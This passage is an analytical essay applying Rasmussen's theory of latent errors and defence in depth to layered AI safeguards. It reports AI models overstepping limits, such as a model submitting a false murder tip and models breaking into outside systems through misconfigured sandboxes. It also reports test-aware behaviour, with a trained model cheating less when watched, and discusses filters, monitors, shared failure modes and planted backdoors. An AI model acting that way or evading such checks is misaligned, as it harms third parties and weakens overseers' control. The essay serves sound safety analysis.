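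Plants that have broken safeguards but no accidents are not evidence against Rasmussen's argument, because he expected masking to keep many such plants free of accidents for years. Accidents alone do not support his argument either. Reason saw the same difficulty in his own theory. He wrote that the comparison between latent failures and pathogens would fail if people could identify these failures only after an accident, and he called for indicators that could be linked to accident rates across many systems.

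Reason cites work by Urban Kjellén from 1983 that compared safe and unsafe companies matched on other characteristics. Senior managers' concern with safety best distinguished the two groups, followed by the quality of the company's safety information system. This fits Rasmussen's emphasis on feedback, although good management may explain both the better information and the fewer accidents.

### Redundancy that works, and hazards that can go

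The Berkeley researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control called them high-reliability organisations and gave redundancy as one reason for their success. On carriers, at least three people share control over the setting of the arresting gear, which stops landing planes. When an air traffic controller has too many aircraft on the screen, colleagues gather round and point silently at danger spots.

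Dulac and colleagues doubt that these cases refute Perrow. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so it is loosely coupled by design. The researchers who studied aircraft carriers did so in peacetime, when a captain can delay flights in bad weather with little harm. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other hazardous activities.

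This visible kind of redundancy is consistent with Rasmussen's argument. But Rasmussen and Batstone expected most businesses to see so much overlap as inefficient and let it deteriorate, though they mentioned the safety circles of some Japanese companies as an exception. If they were right, redundancy lasts in work that can't be done at all unless it is done safely, but is at risk when companies see it as an expense.

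Dulac and colleagues object to the whole debate on more basic grounds. They hold that redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and that engineers should first try to remove the hazard, for example by using a harmless material or a simpler design. Redundancy also gives no protection against accidents in which every part works as specified. In 1999 the legs and software of the Mars Polar Lander both worked as designed, but the software treated a signal from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines too early.

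They support their ranking of methods with examples rather than measured costs, and some hazards cannot be removed. A nuclear reactor, for example, needs radioactive fuel to produce power. But removing a hazard also removes the need to build layers of protection against it and keep testing them. All 15 people who died at Texas City were in or near temporary office trailers that the company had placed close to the blowdown drum. If the trailers had been farther away, those people might have survived even with every alarm broken.

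## Does the argument apply to layered AI safety measures?

AI developers rely on defence in depth too. A company that runs a large language model, a program that writes text and can carry out tasks on a computer, typically protects it with several layers:

- Safety training makes the model likely to refuse harmful requests.
- Filters, also called classifiers, are separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones.
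- Monitors search the records of the model's activity for misconduct, either live or afterwards.
- Human reviewers read what the monitors flag.
- Security measures stop outsiders from stealing the model, and confine it during tests to a closed environment called a sandbox.
- Managers decide whether to release the model, and to whom.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that researchers at Google DeepMind invoke it in their plan against misuse. Developers combine layers because none is good enough alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs."

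### Techniques that fail together

Leonard Dung and Florian Mai asked how far AI safety techniques share weaknesses. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always coincided.

They examined seven techniques, all of which work through the training or design of the model:

- **Human feedback:** people score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
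- **AI feedback:** another model gives the scores, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which researchers hope will end up better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards it.
- **Amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker models, and training builds the combined skill into a stronger model.
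- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside the network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

Dung and Mai then went through seven conditions under which a technique might fail.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot pay the cost of safety | Amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
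| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, Scientist AI | |
| Models begin early in training to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, amplification, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, amplification | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
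| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest to add to current models, but all three may fail under the same five conditions. A company that used all three would therefore have less redundancy than it would with three independent safeguards. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only weakness they clearly share is the last one in the table, but nobody has yet shown debate working in a leading general-purpose model. Dung and Mai also recommend Scientist AI and amplification, which they say have the fewest failure modes, although they list four for amplification and only two for representation engineering.

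They call the analysis exploratory. It lists conditions without estimating how likely each one is. Two techniques that share a weakness in theory may also still fail on different occasions. They do cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model. Several standard training methods, used together, failed to remove it.

Shared weaknesses are a separate problem from the hidden erosion Rasmussen described. Human feedback and AI feedback could fail together and the developer could see it happen. A filter could also stay broken unnoticed for months even if no other layer had the same fault. Dung and Mai recommend layers that differ from one another, while Rasmussen recommended checking the layers a company already has. Dung and Mai also left out monitors and safety tests, which matter more for Rasmussen's argument because someone can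 switch off a monitor without changing the model.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the form, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it.

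CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also covers cases where models got around technical restrictions on real websites. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

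Neither safety training nor the test set-up stopped the model from sending the form, and Anthropic's monitoring did not lead to a prompt warning. According to Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, the company found the October cases in a review that began in July. The dates do not show how much of the 81 days Anthropic spent finding the tip and how much it spent investigating before it told the police.

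The website's spam screening was the layer that worked, though Anthropic did not run it and had probably never counted it among its safeguards. If the tip had reached a detective, someone might have traced it within days. The screening prevented harm, but it also removed the most likely source of a complaint. This is masking in Rasmussen's sense, except that the working layer and the failed ones belonged to separate organisations.

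The rest of his argument fits less well. Nothing published about the case suggests that Anthropic's layers had once been stronger, or that anyone weakened them to save money. The failure also left traces, unlike a disconnected trip in a chemical plant. The police site had kept the tip, and Anthropic reconstructed what its model had done, but no one had looked at the evidence sooner.

### Eleven months without filters

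A safeguard that Anthropic found switched off in 2026 is a better example of a latent error. The company uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access, and that many of the firms that hired them could not have screened out even a less capable attacker.

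A software flag meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic. This was a common-cause failure, because one setting disabled both a layer and the means of noticing its loss.

Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people had sent on these platforms in the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers played attackers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

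It is less certain that other layers masked the fault. Safety training may have hidden the missing filters, because a filter has nothing to block when the model refuses a dangerous request. But the search suggests that hardly anyone made a serious attempt. When serious attempts are rare, a fault can stay hidden even where there is only one safeguard.

The effect on Anthropic's risk assessment was close to what Rasmussen had warned of. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) appeared while the filters were off and rated the risk from its models as very low. The company has since corrected the rating to low and admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic had rated the risk without checking that the filters ran on every route to the model. It added that the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

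### Faulty test environments

Anthropic also discovered that Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations while being tested on their hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test environments, leaving them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such break-ins, all in tests built by the same partner.

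These faults stayed hidden because they rarely had consequences. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some records, which led it to a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

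Masking by other layers explains little here, because Anthropic had deliberately removed some of them. The models ran without the released versions' safeguards against hacking, as is usual in such tests. The sandbox therefore had to hold, but nobody had made sure that it would.

In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office noted that the company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office also argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. An outside tip also led Anthropic to discover in April that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to one of the company's most capable models without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so most of the delay was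 in discovering it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new filter that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The filter then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Сизов, Anthropic had also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations by the time of its October report.

Most of these examples come from Anthropic, but this does not mean that its safeguards are worse than those of other developers. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own. A company that does not look for disconnected layers would have none to report, even if they existed.

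### Commercial pressure

Rasmussen expected competition to weaken several layers at once. Dung and Mai make the related argument that private companies are unlikely to accept a high "safety tax", for fear of falling behind. The safety tax is what developers give up to make a system safe, often some of its performance. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared that it and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His statement is evidence of how an insider sees the pressure, but it does not show that the pressure has weakened any particular safeguard.

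There is also evidence of restraint. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that both companies were slowing some releases and pausing some training, though neither was stopping. This resembles the inward step that Cook and Rasmussen said follows a widely reported accident.

Changes to a company's own limits are harder to judge. Anthropic's threshold for stricter precautions used to be AI that could "significantly help" people build new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, but is now AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Its August report acknowledged that its models may give such people significant help but found that the models do not meet the new threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects AI companies to adjust their thresholds whenever a model crosses one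 in a way that seems harmless. Such adjustments would be a creeping marginal boundary, but a company may also have good reasons to replace a vague limit with a more exact one.

None of the disclosures traces a failed layer to cost-cutting. A software flag disabled the biological filters, and a configuration error opened the test environments. The AI cases therefore support Rasmussen's account of latent errors much better than his account of how competition erodes layers.

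### Where software is easier to check

An AI company that keeps its records can rerun a filter on old conversations, as Anthropic in effect did with the contractors' messages, whereas a chemical company cannot rerun last year's production to see whether the relief valve would have opened. Tests also take little effort. A program could check every route to the model once a day by sending a request that the filter ought to block, which would have cut the eleven-month gap to about a day.

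It would have worked only if someone had put the contractor platforms on the list of routes, but the February report had overlooked them. Rasmussen's remark that identifying hazards is an art also applies here.

Software does not corrode, so a filter usually stops working because someone has changed something. A company can therefore test the filter after every change as well as at fixed intervals. This is harder with a valve that corrodes at an unknown rate.

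People also deliberately try to defeat AI safeguards. When users publish the tricks they find, developers get the visible feedback that a nuclear operator lacks. Attackers who keep their tricks secret provide no such feedback, and they make accidents more likely than a calculation based on chance faults suggests. Suppose three independent layers each fail 5% of the time, so that one attempt in 8,000 gets through. Someone who makes 10,000 attempts has about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once, and more if they learn from each failure. That many attempts should stand out in the logs if the logging works and someone reads them.

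### Where AI is harder to check

AI companies replace their models every few months, whereas a valve tested in January is still the same valve in June. A failure rate measured on one model may therefore be wrong for the next. Thezvi notes that when Anthropic reviews a new model before using it internally, most of the evidence comes from earlier versions of that model.

The same family of models also works in several layers. Claude models do much of Anthropic's programming, and other Claude models monitor them and review their code. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the contractors' conversations for misuse. Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 check a draft of the August risk report. That check had some value, since the model criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". But if models with similar training have the same blind spots, a monitor may miss the behaviour it should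 catch.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's safety document for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip. In invented scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, the model often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic did not publish the full results because it was not confident that they represented the model's behaviour in a real situation. The scenarios had little in common with a web form, so even reliable results might not have predicted the tip.

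An experiment in Anthropic's August report shows the effect more directly. Researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating. In one coding test, it cheated significantly less when they presented the task as a test for cheating, while the model from before this training hardly changed its behaviour. Because the researchers produced the cheating on purpose, the result is little evidence of how often ordinary models behave this way. But it shows a limit to Rasmussen's advice to find errors sooner, because more frequent tests do not help if the model behaves well only while someone is testing it.

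### What Rasmussen's remedies would require

To apply Rasmussen's advice, an AI company would need a measured failure rate for each layer on its own, a maximum time between tests, and someone responsible for the whole set.

Measuring one layer alone means switching off the others, so that they cannot hide its failures. This can be dangerous, as the hacking tests show, because the models had fewer safeguards when the sandbox failed. A company would have to check the sandbox before each test of this kind.

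Anthropic's monitors pass suspicious activity to a second stage that removes false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. According to thezvi, the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also discards most of the real problems for two kinds of case. With these measurements, Anthropic can decide whether to loosen the second stage or hire more reviewers.

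The time limit would have to be short. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and one of those reports came out while the filters were missing and nobody had noticed. A sensible rule would require a daily automatic test and a fuller one whenever the company changes the model, the filter or the software that connects them.

To oversee the whole system, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, which it calls "eyes on everything". This is close to observability-in-depth, although the search would again rely on AI models. Thezvi thinks the company is still some way from achieving it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review of the risk reports but has not yet done so.

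Outside reviewers can find some weaknesses by reading a company's documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of the February report, found that a conclusion about the models' abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. But the report did not mention the contractor platforms, so reviewers could not have learned from it that the biological filters were missing. To find a gap like that, an auditor would have to list every route to the model and send a test request through each one.
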